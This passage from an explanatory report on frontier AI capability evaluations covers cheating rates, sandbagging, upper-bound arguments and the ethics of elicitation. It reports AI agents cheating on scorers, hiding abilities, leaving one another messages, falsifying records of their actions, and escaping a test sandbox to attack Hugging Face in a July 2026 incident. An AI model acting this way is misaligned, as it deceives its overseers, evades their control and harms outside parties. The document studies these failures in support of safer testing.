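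More recent figures are higher, but they count attempts to cheat, not successes. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a score, and says that to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its results. CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successes, so an attempt rate of 14% doesn't mean a score is 14 points too high.

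Asking models not to cheat may not help much. METR added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. With only 20 runs per version, the increase could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a large fall. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* still recommends clear rules, partly because some of CAISI's own prompts had never told models that they couldn't look up solutions. It adds that evaluators must enforce the rules, or models that ignore them will score higher.

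Evaluators also can't rely on a model to admit what it did. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked, and often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. In 2025, METR had been more optimistic about reading models' reasoning, which matched what the model did in the cases its classifier flagged. But METR read few of the unflagged cases, so it couldn't tell how often models cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning.

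### How to score a run that cheated

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task. It succeeds without cheating in 50, fails without cheating in 30 and succeeds by cheating in 20. Its score is 50% if evaluators count the cheating attempts as failures, 70% if they count them as successes, and 62.5% (50 out of 80) if they discard them.

There is no clearly right way to score attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly, but it may have taken a shortcut on tasks it could do. Counting them as successes credits the model with solving tasks when it only exploited a flaw in the scorer. Discarding them removes the hardest tasks from the evaluation if the model mostly cheats when a task is too hard for it.

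METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the task's secret tests.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon at 50% reliability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
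| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and discarding the runs in which the model cheated left it with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most here. METR therefore relied largely on evidence from outside the test, OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR was finding such capabilities harder to measure.

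CAISI suggests discarding attempts that involve cheating when they are rare and automatically scoring them as failures when they are common. It also recommends closing the loopholes, for example by deleting files that reveal the answer or adding tests the agent can't see. Of these options, only rerunning the repaired task shows whether the model can do it without cheating. But this takes longer, and earlier models' scores on the old version may no longer be comparable.

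### What METR's checks would miss

METR's 2024 guidelines include several checks that can catch an inflated score, and its current procedure adds a review of suspicious runs, but each of these has gaps.

| Check | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| Look for signs of memorisation, such as text copied from a known solution, finished code on a task that normally takes debugging, or a high score despite poor reasoning | A solution that the model remembers but rewrites in its own way |
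| Compare the score on each task with scores on tasks of similar difficulty | A loophole that works on many tasks, so that none stands out |
| Look for large differences between runs of the same task | A cheat that works every time |
| Treat any success on a very hard task as a possible lucky guess | Inflated scores on tasks of medium difficulty |
| Compare the development and test scores | A fault that affects both sets, such as a bug in a shared scoring program |
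| Try the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4 | Cheats that only stronger models discover |
| Flag suspicious runs with AI models, keyword searches and human reading, then have several people review them | Cheats that nobody flags |

METR's strict standard for throwing out successes also has a gap. Under it, evaluators may change a task and rerun it only if the code differs from the task's specification or if people now find the task significantly easier. CAISI's original CVE-Bench instructions didn't say that models had to use the named vulnerability. On a strict reading, a model that crashed the server some other way had met the specification, and its success would have counted under METR's rule.

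METR tested two ways of finding cheating in a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Manual inspection of unusually high scores found three cases and an AI monitor found four, but only two cases were found by both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population, multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases, one more than the five METR knew about. The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. It also assumes that the methods miss cases independently, but both could easily miss a subtle cheat with an ordinary score.

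## When elicitation can support an upper bound

One valid success, such as breaking into a test network without cheating or help, shows that a model has a capability. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers chose the wrong prompt, harness or budget, so it is evidence only about the protocols they tried. Evaluators who want to show that a model is safe have mostly failures as evidence, and they need to use them to support a claim about every protocol that someone could carry out within a given budget.

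### Zero successes in 30 runs

Suppose a model attempts a hacking task 30 times under one protocol and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095. The testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 10%. A handy approximation for n failures in a row is 3/n.

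A rate just under 10% can still be dangerous. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all 30 runs about 21% of the time, yet an attacker who could try 100 times would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 runs without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. METR normally runs each task six times, and six failures on one task are compatible with any success rate up to 39%. METR can still estimate a time horizon because it combines results from more than a hundred tasks.

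When the failures come from different tasks, however, the bound applies only to the average success rate on tasks of that kind. A model that fails once on each of 30 tasks might still succeed every time on one such task in 20. GPT-5's results partly followed this pattern. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

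More runs can't make up for a bad protocol. If the harness lacks a tool that the task requires, 3,000 failed runs give a precise estimate only of how the model performs without that tool.

### The argument from prompting

To infer an upper bound on a model's capabilities from its failures, evaluators have to argue that nothing they left out would have improved its performance much. Redwood Research breaks this argument into premises and distinguishes two risks. The first is that other people might prompt, equip or fine-tune the model better than the testers did. The second is that something in real use might bring out abilities that the model didn't show in the evaluation.

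When the danger comes from people misusing a model, an upper bound depends mostly on the testers having at least as much labour and skill as the likely attackers. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than a terrorist acting alone, and it can read the same published research on harnesses.

The danger from the model itself requires a longer argument. Suppose the testers only prompt a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. They then need three premises:

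- They have listed all the plausible reasons the model might underperform. Redwood Research's list includes sandbagging, a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating people instead of working out the best approach.
- The helpful-only training removed most of these. This is plausible for an aversion to harm, because it would have shown up on any harmful tasks in the training data, and the training would have reduced it.
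- Whatever the training left in place is unlikely to matter. The main worry is a model that sandbags only on a few strategically important tasks, which the training may never have included.

Evaluators could argue against selective sandbagging by showing that the model can't come up with the strategy, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it does worse on harder problems in the usual way. A model that held back on only a few tasks would have conspicuous gaps in its abilities. If it held back on many, it would have to keep underperforming despite engineers' efforts to improve it on those tasks.

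The claim that models can't come up with the strategy is much less plausible now than when Redwood Research published its analysis, when models seemed barely capable of this kind of deceptive reasoning. By June 2026, METR had observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, since OpenAI would probably also notice more worrying tendencies. But METR said it might be more concerned about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

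Trends and patterns of difficulty help testers spot a suspiciously low score only when they know what to expect. For example, nobody knows how good a model should be at manipulating its own internal activity to fool a probe, so a low score on that task would not stand out.

The list of reasons can also be incomplete. Qwen3.8-27B did badly in the Goose harness because it kept calling tools that Goose doesn't have, and helpful-only training would not have fixed that.

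### The argument from fine-tuning

If testers fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and then test it on others, they need to argue that the training would remove sandbagging, rather than that sandbagging is unlikely. This argument assumes that a model that underperforms on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, that the training penalises underperformance, and that the penalty is enough to eliminate it.

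If there are few tasks, a model might underperform only on the ones used for testing. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and randomly assign five to training and five to testing. If the model sandbags only on the task about colluding with other models, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, in which case the model is never trained on it. The same problem can arise when testers deliberately make the two sets different so that training doesn't simply teach the skill they want to measure.

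Even when the training and test tasks are alike, the model sees demonstrations that someone else wrote during supervised fine-tuning, but sees its own output during the test. A model that can recognise its own writing could therefore imitate the demonstrations faithfully and still hold back in the test. One possible remedy is to write demonstrations that switch unpredictably between the model's text and a person's.

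The training may fail to penalise underperformance if the people who write the demonstrations or grade the answers can't tell what the model's best work would look like. They can partly compensate by spending a week on something the model produces in five minutes. But the model's best strategy may be one that no person would use. On RE-Bench, AI agents ran the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like the experts could make them worse. Reinforcement learning can discover strategies that people wouldn't use, but only if the model tries them. There are so many ways to hide a message in ordinary text, for instance, that a model may go through training without trying the ones it is best at.

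Finally, training that penalises underperformance can still leave some of it in place. Demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. Redwood Research expects that "do not sandbag" is a simple lesson that takes few examples, and the results with password-locked models mostly support this. Rare sandbagging is harder to remove, because training barely penalises a model that holds back on one task in a thousand, even though that task may be the dangerous one. Some future models might also learn new skills during a month-long job in ways that developers can't reproduce in training.

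A model could also deliberately resist elicitation, for example by avoiding good strategies during reinforcement learning ("exploration hacking"). Testers can counter this by suggesting a strategy and checking whether the model carries it out competently. "Gradient hacking", in which a model arranges its own workings so that training can't change its goals, is more speculative. Redwood Research worries more about the mundane failures.

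Testers can check the last premise by hiding a skill in a model and trying to recover it, but this only confirms that they recovered performance they already knew about. They can't build a test case for abilities that a real model may have but nobody has observed.

### What automated search can and can't support

Automated search is most useful against poor exploration. A program can try hundreds of strategies, including some that a person would not think of, and it can build training data from the model's own successful attempts when human demonstrations are scarce or unhelpful. If a long search and a skilled human team both fail to raise a score, the case for an upper bound is stronger than if only one of these methods had been used.

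This works only when the scoring program is reliable and its scores can guide the search toward better results. An all-or-nothing score on a very hard task may not guide it.

Other premises need human judgement, such as whether the list of reasons for underperformance is complete, whether the test tasks resemble the real danger and whether the red team is a fair stand-in for likely attackers. A failed search is also weak evidence against sandbagging, especially if the same model is both the builder and the target, because a target with a reason to hide its abilities could have the same reason to write a poor harness.

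Attackers can use search software too. An upper bound based on manual elicitation stops being valid once the likely attackers can use a builder model to do the elicitation.

### Allowing for what nobody tried

Evaluators can allow for untried methods by adding a safety margin to the score. If S is the measured score and m the margin, the proposed bound is

U = S + m

and the evaluators check whether U is below the level they consider dangerous. The difficulty is choosing m.

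One guide to the size of the margin is how much better elicitation has raised scores in the past. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., early 2025) reported that a better harness raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from about 33% to 62.2%. Covering that gain would have required a margin of at least 29 points, but it was one old model on one benchmark. On Cybench, the study's forecasts for low and high elicitation were only 11 points apart, which Pimpale and colleagues thought was probably because people had put much less effort into that benchmark. Evaluators who base a margin on a neglected benchmark will therefore tend to make it too small.

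A second team can also try to beat the score. If an independent team with similar resources raises it from 40% to 42%, further large gains look less likely. If the team reaches 60%, then 40% was far too low to be an upper bound, and 60% may be too low as well. The second team should use different methods from the first, or it will probably miss the same things.

No evaluation team can match the combined effort of everyone who might work on a model over several years. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the evaluation as harnesses improve, and restrict access if the score gets too high. If the weights are published or stolen, the developer can no longer restrict access, so the margin has to cover future improvements from the start.

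Evaluators can also plot the score against the effort spent and extend the curve. Suppose a model scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 50% with 10 million. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, it will score 70% with 1 billion tokens. If each tenfold increase adds half as much as the one before, it will score 57.5% with 1 billion and never exceed 60%. Both curves fit the two measurements. A third measurement at 100 million tokens would help, since the curves predict 60% and 55% there. But with 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points, as large as the difference.

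A curve like this shows only how the score changes with the kind of effort that was varied. A score that stops rising with more tokens might still rise with a better harness. A search can also stall and then improve, as Meta-Harness did on Terminal-Bench 2. Many of the token curves that McFadyen and colleagues measured had not flattened even at very large budgets.

### A forecast from 2025 and what happened

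Pimpale and colleagues extended a different curve, which plots scores against release dates. They used a straight line to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, from its release date, and an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. The low-elicitation forecast used a simple harness that limited each attempt to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best public results. When they tested the method on older data from other benchmarks, its typical error for the leading models was 9.5 percentage points.

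For January 2026, they forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. They expected the best score to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 80.8%, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% about two months later. The high-elicitation forecast was therefore roughly 6 points too high at the start of the year, within the method's usual error, and it predicted 90% about a month too early. That is a good result for a forecast made a year ahead, particularly as Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low because it left out models' growing use of test-time compute. These scores can't be used to test the low-elicitation forecast, which assumes the simple harness and its limits.

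Even an accurate central forecast isn't an upper bound, because the outcome should exceed it about half the time. Someone who needed to be ready for a score of 90% should have planned for October 2025, the early end of the forecast interval.

### METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR published an upper-bound argument about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR assessed whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months, either by making AI researchers more than ten times faster or by acquiring resources and evading shutdown on their own. It concluded that both were unlikely unless progress broke sharply from its trend.

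| Step in the argument | What it rested on |
|---|---|
| The model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes | Tests on 170 tasks, with up to 32 million tokens per attempt |
| Better elicitation would not change the conclusion | Tests of two other harnesses, and OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model was not hiding its abilities | A review of 81 transcripts, and OpenAI's assurances that it had not suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
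| OpenAI's models would stay below a 20-hour time horizon for six months | Extrapolation from past growth, and confidential information from OpenAI |
| A time horizon below 20 hours is too short for either danger | METR's judgement, based on how earlier agents had performed outside tests |

METR checked several ways in which its estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes could be too low. The model improved with extra tokens, but gained little beyond 5 million per attempt. It did worse in both of the other harnesses, with a time horizon of under an hour in Codex, although METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting successful cheating as legitimate raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR considered even this estimate to be far from concerning, but the top of the interval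 is close to 20 hours before allowing for any further progress.

For the extrapolation, METR resampled its data many times and estimated from each sample how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had grown. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in use internally 60 days earlier, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR raised the bound to 20 hours because other reasonable methods gave different answers. All of these methods excluded breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power.

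The tests provided little direct evidence about tasks as long as 20 hours. METR calculated that an imaginary agent matching the best result by any agent on every task would have a measured time horizon of about 10 hours. METR also tried two software projects that it estimated would take a person more than 20 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each. By the zero-success calculation, five failures only put the success rate below about 45%, slightly under the 50% that defines a time horizon.

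Extrapolation also carries any elicitation gap forward. If METR's harness had elicited only half of every model's true time horizon, the trend would still have looked smooth, but the projection would have been half the correct value. The assurance that OpenAI had shared its best techniques was meant to cover this possibility. METR assumed the assurances were true without independently verifying any of them.

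### How the bound held up

The projection held for OpenAI's next models. Wikipedia's *METR* article lists time horizons of 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 6 hours 30 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex, about half the projected worst case.

Anthropic's models improved faster. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In March 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If applied to the whole industry, METR's 13-hour worst case would have been wrong within about four months.

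People who knew the data well also underestimated this progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best model's time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who had since joined METR, judged the forecast much too conservative.

METR's argument set aside the possibility of a break in the trend, but one may already have begun at another company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's later estimate that Anthropic's scores had been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025, the month before the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report came out. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence.

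### Bounds on newer models

METR's 2026 reports still combine tests, trends and information from developers, but their conclusions depend less on the tests. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, hoping for a quick upper bound, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on results that looked roughly on trend and a small amount of supporting evidence from Anthropic. The report on GPT-5.6 Sol later that month is more like the one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a time-horizon test and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. However, cheating made the measured time horizon too uncertain to support the conclusion.

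By September, METR (2026) was relying mainly on Anthropic's information and background trends to assess Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and provided a staff member for an interview. METR added a few tests of its own. Later that month, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, compared with 170 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again combined its own tests with a questionnaire and an interview. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

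Relying on developers' evidence is a problem if that evidence is poor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

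METR has since had much deeper access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

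## The ethics of eliciting dangerous capabilities

Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. If its developer then publishes the weights, nobody can recall them when someone finds a better harness. Strong elicitation reduces that risk but creates others. A team that works hard to make a model write exploits may end up with working exploits, a method for producing more, and a fine-tuned model that hacks better than the original and that attackers would want to steal.

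Critics of evaluation groups sometimes argue that evaluators either miss important capabilities and wrongly reassure people, or get good at elicitation and end up doing capabilities research in public. Evaluators can avoid some of this problem by matching their effort to the decision their results will inform. Once a model has crossed the level at which its developer promised stronger safeguards, further elicitation produces more hazardous material without changing what the developer should do. A low score warrants more effort, because someone may rely on it. If the model lacks the skill, even intense prompting will produce little dangerous material, although fine-tuning might teach it the skill.

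### Publishing the method

Other researchers can't check a score without knowing how the testers got it. Publishing the method also warns other companies and governments. If an easy technique gets weapons advice out of one company's model, other companies need to try it on theirs, and governments need to know that earlier safety claims were too optimistic.

The same description helps anyone who wants the weapons advice, and it may speed up AI progress generally. How much it helps depends on what others are already doing. In METR's 2024 experiment, OpenAI's post-training helped much more than METR's own improvements, so an evaluator's general-purpose harness may add little to what developers already do. Companies that sell coding agents have a strong incentive to improve them, but few companies are trying to make models better at planning a biological attack, so an evaluator's method in that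 field could be the best that exists.

A reusable automated search is riskier to release than an expert's private notes. The notes might record a dozen prompts that worked on one model but may not work on the next, and they are most useful to another expert. A search program writes new prompts for each new model. It is cheap to run for short tasks, and the person running it doesn't have to understand why the prompts work.

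The program still needs practice tasks and a way to score the answers, which are hard to make for dangerous skills. A scorer that can tell a working attack plan from a faulty one is itself hazardous, because its user can learn which mistakes to fix. Testers could therefore publish a general search algorithm, the score, the budget and the size of the gain, and share the scorer, the winning prompts and the logs only with people who need them. This makes full replication harder for outsiders, but a second team given access to the restricted material could still do it.

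### The July 2026 incident

Running a test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a piece of software through one particular vulnerability. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the filters that block hacking in its products to estimate the models' maximum capability.

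OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, without direct access to the internet. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

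It seems the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many had tasks they could not solve in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to make a false solution pass. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway, partly because they expected the results to help the other agents.

No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests. Those tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

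(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part, and OpenAI had given some of them far larger budgets than its products allow. Large budgets, hard tasks and disabled safeguards help testers avoid underestimating a model, but in this case they also contributed to an attack on another company.

Testers may be able to separate the two. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models its production harness and a system prompt that encourages them to stay within bounds. The models then compromised out-of-scope systems at less than 1% of the baseline rate. Testers could keep the large budgets and state clearly which systems are off limits, though they would need to check that this doesn't also lower the score. They shouldn't rely on instructions alone, because ExploitGym's instructions already told agents to use only the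 intended vulnerability, and the agents put enormous effort into getting around that rule.

Publishing the benchmark's design also unexpectedly changed how some agents behaved. The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents then developed ways to falsify the record of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale tests of these methods. Anyone deciding how much to publish about an evaluation now has to consider that the models being tested may read it.

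### What testers owe to outsiders

Hugging Face and its users had not agreed to the risks, as testers can, so the testers' first duty is to keep the experiment from affecting them. To do so, they need to plan for agents that attack the test environment itself, even when the task gives them no reason to. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one failure doesn't open a path to the internet.

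Someone with the authority to stop the test also has to monitor it. On June 27, about two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. On July 5, OpenAI shut down an internal service that agents had taken over, but resumed the hacking evaluations two days later. It estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

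Testers can also avoid giving agents impossible tasks. ExploitGym had estimated that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Impossible tasks are often hard to tell from very difficult ones, which are useful for measuring strong models. But testers could let agents report, without penalty, that a task looks impossible, so that cheating isn't the only alternative to failure. This might also have helped in PostTrainBench, where agents broke the rules after repeated failed attempts at training.

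When containment fails, the testers owe the people affected prompt notice and help with repairs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and published its first account the next day. It also notified the owners of other services its agents had accessed with exposed credentials, and reported the flaws to the maker of the vulnerable software. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations after such incidents, and that these investigations would need extensive access to models and records.

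### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped, and misleading the public about how strictly it controlled its tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

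The suit, whose allegations remain unproven, relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and said it had published reports, notified organisations and strengthened safeguards.

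One complaint is that OpenAI deliberately leaves out safeguards when it experiments with models. On its own, this is a weak criticism of a capability test, because a model that refuses to hack reveals little about how well it can hack. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI removed the safeguards without making the environment secure enough. OpenAI gives this some support in its technical report, where it acknowledges that early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The California Attorney General cites OpenAI as saying that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI writes in its report that an internal alert on July 19 led to the discovery.

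In the suit, the state also argues that people who use internet-connected computers shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' experiments. The developer chooses the test and profits from the model, so it has a stronger obligation than the public to pay for containment and damage, even though the public benefits when a developer learns before release that its model is dangerous.

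### The people who elicit by hand

Red-teamers, who act as attackers, may spend hours asking a model for abuse, threats or instructions for violence and reading what it produces. They have to think up the requests themselves, whereas content moderators review material that other people made. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this role-playing can cause psychological harm of its own, and that employers should treat it as a workplace safety issue. They look for remedies in other jobs with similar demands, including acting, therapy and war photography. They argue from these parallels and don't measure how often red-teamers are harmed.

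An earlier study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), was more reassuring. About 300 US crowdworkers made nearly 39,000 attempts to get harmful responses from Anthropic's models. The researchers warned them about the content and let them choose topics they could tolerate. In a survey, the workers generally said they enjoyed the task and reported little distress. But about 50 people made most of the attempts, and workers who found the task upsetting had probably done less of it or left. A short survey also can't detect effects that build up over months.

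Consent means little if workers don't know what they will see, or if they lose income when they turn down a topic. Paying workers per successful attack creates a similar problem, because it rewards them for continuing with whatever produces the worst responses. Confidentiality agreements may also keep them from discussing the work with outsiders, so the employer should provide someone they can talk to.

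Pay for related work has sometimes been very low. In 2023, *TIME* reported that workers in Kenya took home less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, and that OpenAI used the labels to build a safety filter. The workers were not attacking a model, but they read similar material, and several described lasting distress.

Automation can take over writing the hostile prompts and reading most of the answers, but the work left to people may be more distressing per hour. Suppose a reviewer used to read 1,000 transcripts, of which 2% were disturbing. An automated search now produces 100,000, and a classifier sends the reviewer the 200 most disturbing ones. The reviewer reads a fifth as many transcripts but sees ten times as many disturbing ones (200 instead of 20). Employers would have to limit exposure directly, because a smaller workload can still contain more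 disturbing material.

Automated review also makes mistakes that people have to catch. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used around $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol to review them. The model wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Other copies of the model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but no team of people could have read that much in six days.

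### Threats and lies in prompts

Some people threaten models, plead with them or invent emergencies, hoping for better answers. Early evidence seemed to support emotional appeals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, added phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts and reported an average relative improvement of 8% on a set of small language tasks.

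Later tests found much smaller effects. After Google's co-founder Sergey Brin remarked that models tend to do better under threat, *Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick et al., 2025) tested threats and offers of money on difficult multiple-choice questions. Neither generally changed the models' overall scores significantly, though some prompts unpredictably helped or hurt on individual questions.

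Evaluators therefore lose little accuracy by leaving threats out of routine tests. However, these results come from older models and don't show whether a threat would overcome a model's refusal. If attackers are likely to try threats, evaluators have a reason to include a few in misuse evaluations.

Some tests are hard to run without deceiving the model. A test of whether an agent would leak a password may need an invented company and a password that opens nothing, because a real password would put someone at risk. Lying to a model only to raise its score is harder to justify. If developers routinely mislead models, the models may learn to treat true statements as part of a test, including a statement that a system is real and off limits. Testers can reduce this risk by using fiction only where the measurement depends on it, and they can record what was false so that reviewers can judge its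 effect.

### The dispute over model welfare

These questions would matter more if models could suffer. Anthropic says it does not know whether its models have moral status, but in October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward them, effective November 12. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes, and "model testing and research". Anthropic enforces it through a feature that lets Claude end a conversation.

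The ban would therefore not normally apply to an evaluator who uses a hostile prompt to measure a capability. The exemption makes sense if such tests prevent serious harm, and without it the policy could discourage people from looking for dangerous behaviour. But it doesn't mean that every hostile prompt in a test is justified. If models might have interests, an automated search that runs a threatening prompt thousands of times for no gain in accuracy would be hard to defend, even as research.

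Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AI systems do not feel or suffer, and that consciousness probably depends on biology. Suleyman also considers Anthropic's reasoning circular, because the company trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. Claude's expressions of uncertainty, on this view, result from that training and are not evidence of an inner life.

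That gives testers equally good reason to distrust a model's complaints about a cruel prompt and a denial from a model that its developer trained to say it feels nothing. Testers cannot tell from either answer whether the model can suffer.

Suleyman's larger worry is that a model that believes it has rights may resist the people overseeing it. He asks readers to imagine that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also believed humans had unfairly imprisoned them. This is a reasonable concern about what developers teach models about themselves, but the incident is limited evidence for it. Wijk and colleagues traced the agents' behaviour mainly to their efforts to fool a scorer, so the agents didn't need to believe in their own rights to be dangerous. Evaluators can also leave out needless threats without telling the model anything about its welfare, so the concern doesn't justify using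 them. Suleyman has since said that Microsoft would not adopt measures like Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

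## What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers can judge a capability score only if they know how the testers obtained it, and most academic papers leave much of that out. The September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag* audits 18,574 papers, nearly all from 2022 to early 2026, that tested named language models on work in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. An AI model extracted details from every abstract and from 4,766 full texts, and two people checked a sample of what it extracted.

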